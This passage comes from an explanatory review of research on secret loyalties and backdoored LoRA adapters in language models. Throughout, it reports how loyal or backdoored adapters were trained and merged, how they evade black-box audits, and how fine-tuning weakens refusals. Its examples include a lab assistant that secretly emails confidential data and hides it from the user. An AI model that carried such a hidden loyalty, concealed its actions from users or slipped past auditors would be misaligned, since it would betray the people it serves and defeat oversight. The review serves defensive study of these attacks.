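Dilution barely weakened the loyalty. The three models, all with 7 billion weights, activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the right conversations. These differences are within sampling error. None activated for a wrong politician. Static techniques found no more than before, and even with full knowledge Petri elicited the loyalty in only 3 of 60 conversations, all with the middle model. The diluted models differed more from the base model on ordinary chats, with a KL divergence of 0.020 to 0.024, about six times that of the first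 four models. The most likely reason is that much of their training consisted of ordinary chats, which would shift ordinary answers whether or not anyone had added a loyalty.

Clean data may even help an attacker. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the summary of Kwon and colleagues' paper, cites work by Clarke and colleagues in which dilution with clean data strengthened certain backdoors.

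Checking the training data worked much better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, rate sample conversations from each mixture from one to five for how concerning they were as training data. In the strongest mixture, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the loyal examples, compared with three of five in the middle mixture and one of three in the weakest. These numbers are tiny, but one such example is enough for a reviewer to start an investigation, because there is no innocent reason for training data to show a chatbot helping with political violence.

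This success owes a lot to how blatant the behaviour was. A monitor looking for concerning material would be much less likely to flag a thousand conversations in which an assistant mildly prefers one supplier's software. Lamerton and Roger did not test such a loyalty, and they warn that attackers may be able to hide a behaviour in data that looks harmless. Checking the data also requires access to it, which a fine-tuning service has but a customer who receives a finished adapter usually does not.

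### A fixed trigger was far easier to train

Lamerton and Roger also used the same kind of adapter to train an ordinary backdoor into the 7B model, so that a set phrase in the input would trigger a set sentence in the reply. The backdoor hardly worked after 640 training examples but worked every time by 896. For a while, the sentence also appeared in as many as 21% of conversations without the phrase, but by 16,000 examples that rate had fallen to 1%.

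The narrow loyalty needed the full training file of about 60,000 conversations to reach roughly 70%. That is more than sixty times as many as the simple backdoor needed, a first rough estimate of how much more data a loyalty takes. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, since the adapter's size and the training method were the same. This is plausible, but they measured the gap for only one loyalty at one model size. The larger file may also help defenders, because a customer who uploads 60,000 conversations to a fine-tuning service leaves much more to find than one who uploads 900.

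### How far the result goes

The main finding, that black-box audits fail when the auditor has no idea who the principal is, looks solid for these models, but the finer comparisons don't. Each technique had no detections in 30 attempts, so its true detection rate could still be as high as 11%. With 20 Petri conversations per model, several of the important differences are within the margin of error.

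The loyalty was also less reliable than the 70% figure suggests, because that figure comes from test conversations resembling the training data. Activation under Petri was mostly lower, even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. An adapter that works only when users phrase things as the training examples did is less useful to a principal, but it is also harder for an auditor to catch, because the behaviour appears in only a small share of possible conversations. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

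The biggest omission in Lamerton and Roger's experiment is white-box testing. Nobody examined the weights or internal activations, or compared the full model with its base, although that comparison takes almost no effort when the adapter is separate. The result therefore measures what an outside auditor can learn by prompting the model, and a host or regulator could have more access than that. Lamerton and Roger conclude that white-box audits and monitoring of training data are probably also necessary. They tested only one extreme behaviour, in one family of models from 2024. Published research on backdoored adapters covers a wider range of behaviours, though mostly ones that serve no principal.

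Smaller projects have followed, including xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, a set of ten rank-16 adapters for the 1.5B Qwen model, released from a July 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties. Their principals include unnamed states, companies, a political leader and an AI executive. Each adapter slants the model's answers on one narrow topic towards its principal's position, which is much closer to what a real principal might pay for. Activation ranged from 50% to 100%, and none of the adapters favoured the wrong principal. The best black-box technique had detection rates of 20% to 80%, depending on the adapter, far higher than Lamerton and Roger's auditors managed. The rates are all multiples of a twelfth or a fifth, which suggests about a dozen test prompts for activation and five for detection. The adapters show that narrow loyalties of several kinds are easy to make on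 a small budget, but provide little evidence of how hard those loyalties are to detect.

*LoyalLens*, a tool from a similar sprint, begins to fill the white-box gap. It reports that questioning a loyal model exposed the loyalty about 0% of the time. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the running internal state that each layer of a model passes to the next, could tell the loyal model apart from a control trained on matching content without the loyalty. An auditor of a suspicious adapter would rarely have such a control. The tool's makers have so far tested it on models they supplied themselves, and a harder test would be a model whose loyalty the investigator does not know. Lamerton has released such a model, *sl-organism-a-7b*, on Hugging Face under the account name Alamerton. It is open only to safety researchers and entrants in a detection challenge, who must work out whether it has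 a secret loyalty at all.

### What a rank-1 adapter can change

All these loyalties are narrow. A broad one would have to cover situations its maker never listed. Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to think an adapter has room for that, even though it holds less than 1% as many numbers as the matrices it modifies. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after models they had trained to write code with hidden security flaws gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

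Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 numbers. That is too few to store hostile opinions about money, history and marriage, so the adapter must be amplifying something the base model learned in its original training.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found direct support for this. They trained the 32B Qwen2.5 model on the insecure code at several ranks and asked it eight open-ended questions, none about code, hundreds of times over. The share of answers that were coherent and misaligned fell as the adapter grew:

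| Rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights produced almost no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a large update has room to learn only the narrow task of writing insecure code, while a small one strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has, because a malicious character would write such code. They detected this persona in the model's activations even before the model was trained as an assistant. The weight changes in their rank-32 adapters also lay along the persona's direction about 3.7 times as much as chance would predict.

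At the same ranks, the 7B and 14B models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time or less, so the effect of low rank appeared somewhere between 14 and 32 billion weights. When Drake and Eberstadt replaced the insecure code with openly bad medical advice, ordinary fine-tuning made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned. So whether a small adapter is more dangerous than a large update depends on the training examples and the base model.

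Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come at this from another side. They trained five models, none larger than 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice on one subject such as medicine, and then measured unsafe advice on other subjects such as home repairs. If p is the rate on the training subject and q the rate on another, the results lie close to a line:

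Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that stretches percentages near 0 and 100, α sets the line's height, and the slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. For each pair of subjects, the five models fell on roughly the same line. Changing the adapter's rank barely moved the line. In the 14B Qwen model, the slopes for adapters and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect, and unsafe behaviour spread less when training changed only the last three layers.

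This does not contradict Drake and Eberstadt, who also saw no effect of rank at 7B and 14B. Together, the two papers suggest that a small adapter can spread a behaviour about as widely as a full-sized update, and in at least one large model more widely. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to flatter users, and the flattery spread to new subjects almost undiminished, whichever layers they trained. Flattery is the closest behaviour in these experiments to a loyalty because it favours someone. But that person is always the user, so the model never has to work out whom to serve or what would help them.

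There is also reason to doubt that such effects are stable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated Turner and colleagues' rank-1 set-up on the 14B model with risky financial advice. The model became broadly misaligned, but about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment for good, and further bad examples had no effect. This happened because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues evened out the lengths, the model could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. They conclude that earlier demonstrations may have overstated how robust the phenomenon is. A principal who needs a loyalty to last for months would have reason to worry about behaviour that depends on the length of the training examples.

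### Why this falls short of a broad loyalty

A model with a broad secret loyalty has to favour one principal throughout and stay quiet when acting would attract attention. An emergently misaligned model does neither. It answers some innocent questions maliciously and others harmlessly, and nobody in particular gains. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 model gave misaligned answers to plain questions about one time in ten, so an auditor would need minutes to find it.

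These experiments support only part of the case. They show that a very small update can reach abilities and dispositions spread across the whole base model. Lamerton and Roger show that a small update can attach behaviour to one named person and keep it quiet elsewhere. Nobody has published an adapter that does both and also lets the model choose its own methods. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still an open question whether current methods can produce broader loyalties. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a 2026 project description from a research training programme, also asks how broad a deliberately loyal model's activation and actions can be.

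The two aims may also conflict. The LessWrong essay warns would-be attackers about emergent misalignment. Training a model to be loyal to one dictator might make it admire authoritarian governments generally, which would reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's fourth model, whose loyalty leaked to similar politicians, is a mild case of this. Negative examples fixed the leak, but they work by showing the model where to stop, and someone building a broad loyalty can't supply examples of every situation. The essay predicts that this difficulty will fade as models improve.

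### When broad loyalties might become feasible

The same essay sets three conditions for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. The principal must be able to train the loyalty as intended, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be capable and well placed enough to do serious damage. The author thinks the first is met or nearly met and is least certain about the second. The third would hold once AI could do AI research by itself, persuade people better than any human can, or control machinery on a large scale. The author expects automated AI research to come first, because a loyal model doing that research could pass its loyalty to the models it helps build.

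Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives the same threshold. Forethought judges that a loyalty active all the time becomes potentially catastrophic when AI reaches the level of human experts in AI research. Both thresholds are for catastrophe, and a broad loyalty that steered a ministry's purchasing or biased a bank's risk reports would do harm well before then. Such a loyalty would need only a model that understands the principal's interests and behaves discreetly.

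Banerjee and Aarne add that the technique used to plant a simple bias in today's models might plant scheming in more capable ones. An adapter redirects what its base model already has, so the same small file might carry a narrow loyalty on one base and a much broader one on its successor. Drake and Eberstadt's jump between 14 and 32 billion weights is a modest example of a base model's size determining what a tiny update can bring out. If this is right, the base model's capabilities are a better guide to what an adapter could do than the adapter's rank.

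Adapters also avoid a problem that the LessWrong essay considers serious. A loyalty planted midway through a model's training has to survive the rest of that training, so the essay argues that the attacker must also train the model to resist correction, which is difficult and creates more behaviour for auditors to find. An adapter is added after the base model's training has finished, and nothing further weakens its loyalty until the provider changes the base. However, the loyalty affects only the requests the adapter handles, and it could pass to later models only if the adapted model were itself doing the research that produces them.

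## What has research on backdoored adapters shown?

Most published attacks on adapters plant ordinary backdoors, which need not serve any principal. They are still useful evidence about secret loyalties because they cover more tasks and more kinds of harm than the loyalty experiments do. In this work, the attacker usually publishes an adapter on a site such as Hugging Face and waits for people to download it.

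### Phishing links, drug names and commands

Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, assumed an attacker with one consumer graphics card, which is enough to train an adapter but not a whole model. This attacker can't see what users type, but can guess what people who download a medical adapter will ask. The adapter must also do its advertised job well, or few people will want it.

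The team trained rank-8 adapters for two families of open models, LLaMA (7, 13 and 33 billion weights) and ChatGLM2 (6 billion). Their simplest attack added examples pairing the trigger with the harmful response to the training data. On LLaMA, about 30% of the data had to be poisoned before this worked well, perhaps because an adapter has so few weights to memorise the link. ChatGLM2 was much easier to attack. With 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, a medical adapter recommended the attacker's chosen drug in more than 92.5% of its replies to a particular request.

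Dong and colleagues also devised two stronger attacks. In the first, they used a more capable language model to rewrite the poisoned examples so that they read naturally. In the second, called Fusion, they trained one adapter heavily on the link between trigger and response, then added it to a popular harmless adapter. The harmless adapter supplied the useful skills and made the other less likely to give the response without the trigger. On the 13-billion-weight model, with 5% of the data poisoned, Fusion raised the share of triggered replies containing a phishing link from about 50% to nearly 100%.

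Without the trigger, the planted text appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most four percentage points, and thirty volunteers who compared answers from clean and poisoned models could hardly tell which was which.

Dong and colleagues then connected the 33-billion-weight LLaMA to LangChain, a framework that lets a model run commands on a computer. When a user asked for a certain common program, the adapted model downloaded and ran a script, a harmless stand-in for malware, from an address the attacker had chosen. Across 100 rewordings of the request, the best adapter ran the script 86% of the time, and it never did so for unrelated commands. In a second test, the model was meant to send phishing emails from the user's account. The simple attack succeeded up to 63% of the time, but Fusion failed, possibly because the instructions for using email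 were much longer.

The attack works only if a victim makes a request that triggers it. Dong and colleagues name this as a limitation, since the response is the same whatever the context, and an operator can remove the adapter once an alert user reports it. But their own attempts to detect the backdoor in advance mostly failed. They had four language models write 600 test prompts of the same general type as the trigger, and the most responsive adapter produced the backdoored response to only 22. One of the four models had written all 22, so a defender who used only the other three would have found nothing. Retraining the adapters on clean data for twice as long as the original training did not remove the backdoors either.

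### One backdoor for many adapters

An attacker who wants to reach many users needs to infect many adapters, because people download different ones for different tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, looked for an efficient way to do this. They started with two adapters for Llama-2-7B, one for writing code and one for mathematics, and trained two kinds of backdoor into them. One made the model give negative answers to questions about a named American politician, and the other made it insert a particular company's name into answers about one of its rivals.

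The poisoned data amounted to 1% to 2% of the adapter's original training data, or 200 to 400 examples for the coding adapter. Another model rated the positivity of answers about the politician at 73 out of 100 before the attack and 30 after it. The coding adapter's test score did not fall. The slant against the politician comes closer to a loyalty than anything in Dong and colleagues' work, because it covered any question about one person and that person's opponents would have welcomed it.

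Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the infected mathematics adapter to locate the backdoor. Besides attention layers, a language model has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Removing the adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers cut how often it inserted the company's name from 92.5% to 35%, while its mathematics score stayed the same. The backdoor and the mathematical skill seemed to be stored in largely different parts of the file.

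If so, an attacker could train one adapter that contains only the backdoor and add it to other people's adapters without any further training. Where a useful adapter (1) and a backdoor adapter (2) both change the same matrix W, the combined output is

h = Wx + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x

so both updates are still there in full. But each also changes the inputs that reach later layers, and neither adapter learned to work with the other's changes. Whether both behaviours survive is therefore a matter for experiment.

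In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment on newer models with three backdoors, which made the model insult the user, refuse to answer, or comply with requests it should refuse. The table gives the results for their recommended method, which combines parts of two backdoor adapters with the useful one. Scores are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Model and job | Score, useful adapter alone | Score after adding the backdoor | Backdoor works |
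|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 86.2 | 85.7 | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B, medical questions | 60.0 | 57.5 | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B, coding | 34.3 | 26.3 | 99.4% |

Performance on common-sense and medical tasks mostly held up, but the coding adapters lost more than a fifth of their score. Anyone who compared an infected coding adapter with the original would see that something was wrong, but someone who tested only the infected one might just think it mediocre.

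Simpler ways of combining the two adapters often lost the backdoor. On the common-sense tests with Llama, the backdoor worked 55% of the time after plain merging. Backdoors that always produced the same sentence were weakened most. After plain merging, a backdoor that made the model refuse requests worked 7% of the time when the refusal was one fixed sentence and 41% when the wording varied.

These numbers are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Each one averages several experiments, but Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Their triggers were also artificial phrases that few users would type by accident. They reply, fairly, that an attacker can make almost any phrase a trigger, but a common phrase would also be more likely to appear in someone's tests. They argue that people will install strangers' adapters because adapters are easy to try and many are available,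 which is evidence of supply more than of use.

### Altering an adapter without its training data

A published adapter often comes without its training data, so an attacker can't poison that data and retrain the adapter. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, needed only the adapter's files and its public description. A language model wrote sample requests suited to the adapter's job, the adapter answered them, and the pairs served as a substitute training set. For the four adapters the team studied most closely, these sets had between 330 and 1,520 examples.

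Chen and colleagues then trained a heavily poisoned adapter and blended it with the original. They measured how much each of the r numbers that matrix A produces mattered to the adapter's ordinary task, and kept more of the original for the numbers that mattered most. The blended adapters scored at most 1.5 points below the originals on their ordinary tasks, and two scored slightly higher.

| Adapter's job | Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Appears with trigger | Appears without it |
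|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | Labels harmful content as safe | A fixed sentence | 82% | 7% |
| Masking personal information | Lets the information through | A fixed sentence | 77% | 18% |
| General conversation | Disparages a politician | A topic | 78% | 35% |
| Medical questions | Recommends a certain brand of medicine | A topic | 67% | 34% |

The last column shows the method's weakness. Topic triggers are harder to search for than fixed sentences, but here the backdoor also fired on about a third of inputs that did not contain the trigger topic. Chen and colleagues call the method stealthy because the alternatives were worse, which is a low standard, since one of them misfired on 78% of such inputs for the conversation adapter. If the inputs resembled ordinary requests, a tester could notice the same brand recurring after only a few medical questions. On two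 further adapters, for Russian satirical news and for database queries, the backdoor worked 94% of the time and misfired on 14% and 26% of inputs, respectively.

The safety judge and the privacy filter are worrying targets because other software relies on their verdicts, so harm can occur without anyone reading an answer. An attacker who could make a company's filter pass selected material would gain something valuable even if the model never produced a suspicious sentence.

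The three teams disagree about how well Fusion, Dong and colleagues' best-known method, works. In Dong and colleagues' own tests on four fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, it succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time. Chen and colleagues got between 21% and 64% from it. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues usually found that the backdoor survived, but Fusion sometimes badly hurt the model's performance on its intended task. In a test where the model had to imitate a television character, Fusion cut the score from 26.8 to 6.1. Chen's and Liu's teams were testing a rival's method on models and tasks they had chosen, so some of the gap may come from settings that suited the newer method. At the least, a high success rate on one adapter is a poor predictor of success on another.

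### An assistant that leaked confidential data

The adapter in this literature that most resembles a spy came from Origin, a security company that sells software for monitoring what AI agents do on a company's computers. Kaplan (2026) built it there and described it in *The Mole in the Model*. He trained it on about 200 synthetic examples, and it runs on a version of Qwen2.5 with only half a billion weights, a model he called "borderline-rubbish".

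The adapted model plays an assistant in a drug company's laboratory. When a researcher mentions confidential data about a compound, the model calls a tool to email the data to an outside address, then helps with the researcher's question without mentioning the email. The plan to do this appears in a block of reasoning that many chat programs hide from the user. The email tool was a stub that sent nothing.

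Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI models, reproduced the demonstration in *LoRA backdoor threat* (September 2026). More than half of its 270 training examples showed harmless behaviour, including ordinary emails to colleagues, so the assistant still handled email normally. Training took about six minutes on a desktop graphics card and produced a 35-megabyte file. Red Hat then loaded the adapter into a running vLLM server and tried four prompts. The base model leaked nothing. With the adapter on, the assistant leaked data on the two prompts that contained confidential material but not on the other two.

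Red Hat reports that the model was clean again once the adapter was gone. That should be true, since loading an adapter doesn't change the base weights, but Red Hat showed only that the adapter was no longer in the server's list of models. It did not show the four prompts being run again. It also says the attack left no lasting trace, but the adapter file was still on the machine's disk, and the server would normally log the call that loaded it.

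Four prompts on a toy model are enough to show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Both companies also concluded that, because nobody can read a model's weights, its actions should be monitored or restricted, which is advice that suits their products. The advice is good for this particular attack, because a firewall can block an email to an unfamiliar address however well the backdoor is hidden. An adapter that softened a safety report or favoured one supplier would produce no such event outside the model for a firewall to block.

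### Where the studies agree

The successful attacks used between about a hundred and a few thousand poisoned examples, which one person can generate in an afternoon with another language model. The poisoned share of the training data matters less when the attacker controls the training, as nearly all of these attackers do. It matters a great deal when the attacker can only slip examples into someone else's data, and Dong and colleagues concede that their attacks weaken in that situation.

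Good scores on an adapter's advertised task are no evidence that it is safe, because backdoored adapters usually keep those scores. The main exception is *LoRATK*'s coding results. *JailbreakLoRA* reports that the attack and the useful skills tend to interfere with each other during training, but a buyer can't count on that interference being visible. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also found that poisoned adapters kept their ordinary performance, and that the attack grew stronger with the adapter's rank.

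Backdoors can also survive when someone combines adapters, so more people could plant one. A contractor could add a backdoor to a customer's existing adapter or a popular public one instead of building a useful adapter from scratch. If the attacker simply added one update to the other, a defender who finds the original adapter can subtract it to isolate the backdoor. This works only if the original is public and somebody thinks to look for it.

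These research teams used only openly available models, the largest of which has 33 billion weights. None of the teams attacked an adapter on a leading company's own service, where the provider may screen the training data and test the result.

### A fixed payload and a principal's interests

Dong and colleagues' medical adapter named the same invented drug whatever the patient's illness. A pharmacist would question the second or third such answer. A model loyal to a drug company would recommend the company's products where they were plausible and keep quiet where a competitor's drug was plainly better. Most success rates in these studies come from checking the output for particular words, so they can't measure this kind of behaviour.

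Some of the demonstrations fall in between. The adapter that disparaged a politician wrote a new answer to each question. Kaplan's leaking assistant responded to a kind of material rather than a set phrase, and it acted for whoever owned the outside address. If a rival drug company had made the assistant, it would fit the definition of a narrow secret loyalty. But its maker had fixed the tool, the address and the occasion in advance. It could not look for another route if the company blocked outgoing email, or hold back if the researcher seemed to suspect something.

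The small amounts of data do not carry over, because Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty needed far more examples than their fixed-trigger backdoor.

It is also unknown whether a covert loyalty would survive merging, because nobody in these studies merged an adapter that had one. A phishing link has nothing to do with writing code, which may be why the two can be stored in separate parts of an adapter. A slant in purchasing advice depends on the skill of giving that advice, so the two would probably share weights, and adding another adapter could weaken both. However, backdoors with varied replies survived plain merging better than those with a fixed sentence, and a loyalty's replies would naturally vary.

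A loyalty may also be harder to activate precisely, because its activation condition depends on meaning. It therefore resembles Chen and colleagues' topic triggers, which often misfired, more than Dong and colleagues' fixed phrases, which hardly ever did. Lamerton and Roger largely solved this problem for one politician by using negative examples. Chen and colleagues' attacker had to invent a substitute for the adapter's whole training set, and may have had too few negative examples.

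Dong and colleagues sorted agents into five levels of capability, from one that carries out exact steps to one that represents its user in everything, and placed their own experiments at the lowest. At the top level, they imagined an agent that talks its user into buying the attacker's products regardless of need, or secretly forwards the user's private medical reports. This describes a broad secret loyalty, though they did not call it that and did not test it.

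### Evidence of real incidents

None of these studies documents a malicious language-model adapter being used against real people. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face, which acknowledged them. On its recommendation, they checked the projects reported on huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and found no Trojan adapters. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state had supplied its AI companies with a ready-made backdoor adapter and found none.

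Neither check could show that such adapters are rare. Backdoors are designed to avoid notice, and a site like huntr lists only the problems people have noticed and reported.

Kaplan did find undisputed cases of political control over weights, but the control was in base models and imposed by law. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold official values, and he cites a study in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 still censored its answers when researchers ran it on their own machines. Users can discover the censorship by asking about a banned subject, and the rule behind it is public.

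His closest precedent for a hidden weakness comes from cryptography. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random number generator designed by the National Security Agency. Anyone with a certain secret number could predict its output. Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that such a number could exist, yet the generator stayed in use until documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the flaw was deliberate. In 2012 an unknown party had also altered Juniper's firewalls to exploit the same weakness for itself. Experts had a published design and a specific suspicion, and that evidence still took about seven years to emerge. Far fewer people would examine an adapter that misbehaves for a single customer.

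## What does an audit of the base model tell you about the model with an adapter on?

People often download an adapter, merge it into a base model and start using the result after no more than a quick check, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. They may feel safe because the base model comes from a well-known developer and has passed an audit. Their reasoning might go like this:

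1. An auditor examined the base model and found no secret loyalty.
2. The adapter is tiny, with less than 1% as many numbers as the matrices it changes.
3. Therefore, the base model has no secret loyalty when the adapter is on.

The first two statements can both be true while the third is false.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

A model computes an answer f(x; W) from an input x and its weights W. An auditor of the base model tests f(x; W), but customers using an adapter get answers from f(x; W + sBA), where A and B are the adapter's matrices and s is a scaling factor. The audit puts no limit on what A and B contain, and someone could train them after it ends.

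The adapter's small size is supposed to make up for this. It would do so only if changing a few numbers always changed behaviour a little, and the rank-1 adapters that cause emergent misalignment already show otherwise. A safety tool provides another counterexample. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked inside an official chat model for the direction in its internal activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then built an adapter that strengthens whatever part of a layer's output already points that way. If v is that direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, and h is the layer's original output, the new output is

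h + λv(vᵀh)

Here vᵀh measures how far h already points along v, and λ sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, the output becomes (3.6, 4). This is a rank-1 update made without training.

Han and Takahashi applied the patch, a rank-1 adapter, to eight other versions of Llama-3.2-1B, seven of them public fine-tunes. These versions had lost an average of 4.9 points on a 100-point safety score compared with Meta's official chat version. The patch raised their scores by about 8.5 points, more than the earlier changes had lowered them. Reversing the sign of this kind of edit can weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi cite work by Arditi and colleagues in which some Qwen chat models complied with up to about 80% of the harmful requests in a standard test after such an edit.

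A weaker version of the argument is that an adapter made for an innocent purpose will leave the audited qualities unchanged. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for refusals of harmful requests. Auditors routinely measure refusal on base models, so although it is different from loyalty, it shows how well their results carry over to models with adapters.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

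In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised the share of answers that scored 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning it on ten other examples, which contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first, raised the share from 0% to 87.3%.

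Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models less safe. Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The starting figures differ between experiments because Qi and colleagues used different system prompts. Answers about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently worsened more than answers on other subjects.

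Those models are now old, and the main Llama-2 experiments changed every weight instead of adding an adapter. Newer evidence from LoRA is more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four open models on five harmless data sets, at ranks 16 and 64. They sent each adapted model 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful before fine-tuning and after training on each of four tasks, using the adapter that did the task best in each case.

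| Base model | Before | Maths problems | Science questions with reasoning | Yes/no reading questions | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

The smallest Llama got worse on every task, while the 4B Qwen model, which started out much less safe, improved on three of the four. The two high figures in the last column are probably wrong. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models tended to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless letters unsafe. An auditor who reused the base model's tests on such an adapter would get nearly meaningless results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest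 rewriting the safety prompts in the format the adapter was trained to answer.

The choice of test matters even when the answers make sense. After training on maths problems, the 8B Llama model was safer than its base on one public collection of harmful prompts and less safe on another. An auditor who used only one collection would have got the wrong general impression.

Other teams found bigger losses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports "substantial safety degradation" after LoRA training on the same maths problems, in the same 8B Llama model and in Gemma-2-2B, though explicitly harmful data did more damage. Part of the disagreement may come from training settings. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they started with very safe models and used low learning rates, so each training step changed the weights only slightly. Qi and colleagues had also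 found that higher learning rates generally did more harm. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that even seemingly trivial changes to the set-up could noticeably change the results.

The content of the training data matters most. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training raised a 3B Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. When 5% of the training examples were explicitly harmful, attacks on LoRA-trained models succeeded 94% to 96% of the time.

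These results rule out a simple repair to the argument. *DataRx* measures the effect of fine-tuning as a gap:

ΔASR = ASR(fine-tuned) − ASR(base)

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. An auditor can't estimate a fine-tuned model's ASR by adding a fixed number of points to the base model's, because even the direction of the change depends on the model and the training data. When harmful answers count as successful attacks, ASR rose by about 26 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning on Alpaca and fell by about 19 points for the 4B Qwen model after maths training.

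A fine-tune's stated purpose is also a poor guide to what has changed, according to Han and Takahashi, who compared public fine-tunes with their official base models on 15 benchmarks. Among the fine-tunes of a small Qwen model, one for coding lost 13 points on safety. Another, for calling software functions, gained 18 points on safety but refused more harmless requests, which lowered its score on that measure by 30 points. The fine-tunes came from several training methods, so the figures aren't specific to LoRA. Most of the models in all these studies have 8 billion weights or fewer, and the exact numbers may not hold for much larger commercial models.

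An adapter can be deliberately trained to be loyal without changing the model's refusals. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models hardly differed from their bases in ordinary conversation. Checking refusals is therefore a useful test of how well an adapter was made, but an adapter that keeps every refusal could still be loyal to someone.

### Backdoors in the base survive

The opposite problem arises when an auditor misses a hidden flaw in the base model. Training an adapter on clean data does not remove the flaw, because the combined weights, W + sBA, still include the base weights W. The adapter can only counteract the flaw's effect.

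*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known work on this kind of persistence, showed that backdoors could survive the safety training that a developer applies to its own model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested the customer's situation more directly. They planted backdoors in three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and the original LLaMA) that made the models misclassify any text containing a trigger. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean examples of three tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

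LoRA training barely weakened the backdoors. The trigger still worked 100% of the time in all six LLaMA experiments, and at least 84% of the time across all three models. Full fine-tuning weakened them more, but not reliably. LLaMA's backdoor still worked between 14% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and the trigger.

Luong and Chen explain the difference by comparing the strength of the two sets of weights. Let σ_pre be the most that the base's weight matrix can stretch any input, and σ_Δ the same quantity for the adapter's update BA. When the trigger is present, the base pushes towards the attacker's answer with strength ρ_bd σ_pre, where ρ_bd is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how effective the backdoor is. The adapter pushes towards the right answer with a strength of at least s ρ_eff σ_Δ, where ρ_eff measures how much it favours the right answer despite the trigger.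 The right answer is certain to win once

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

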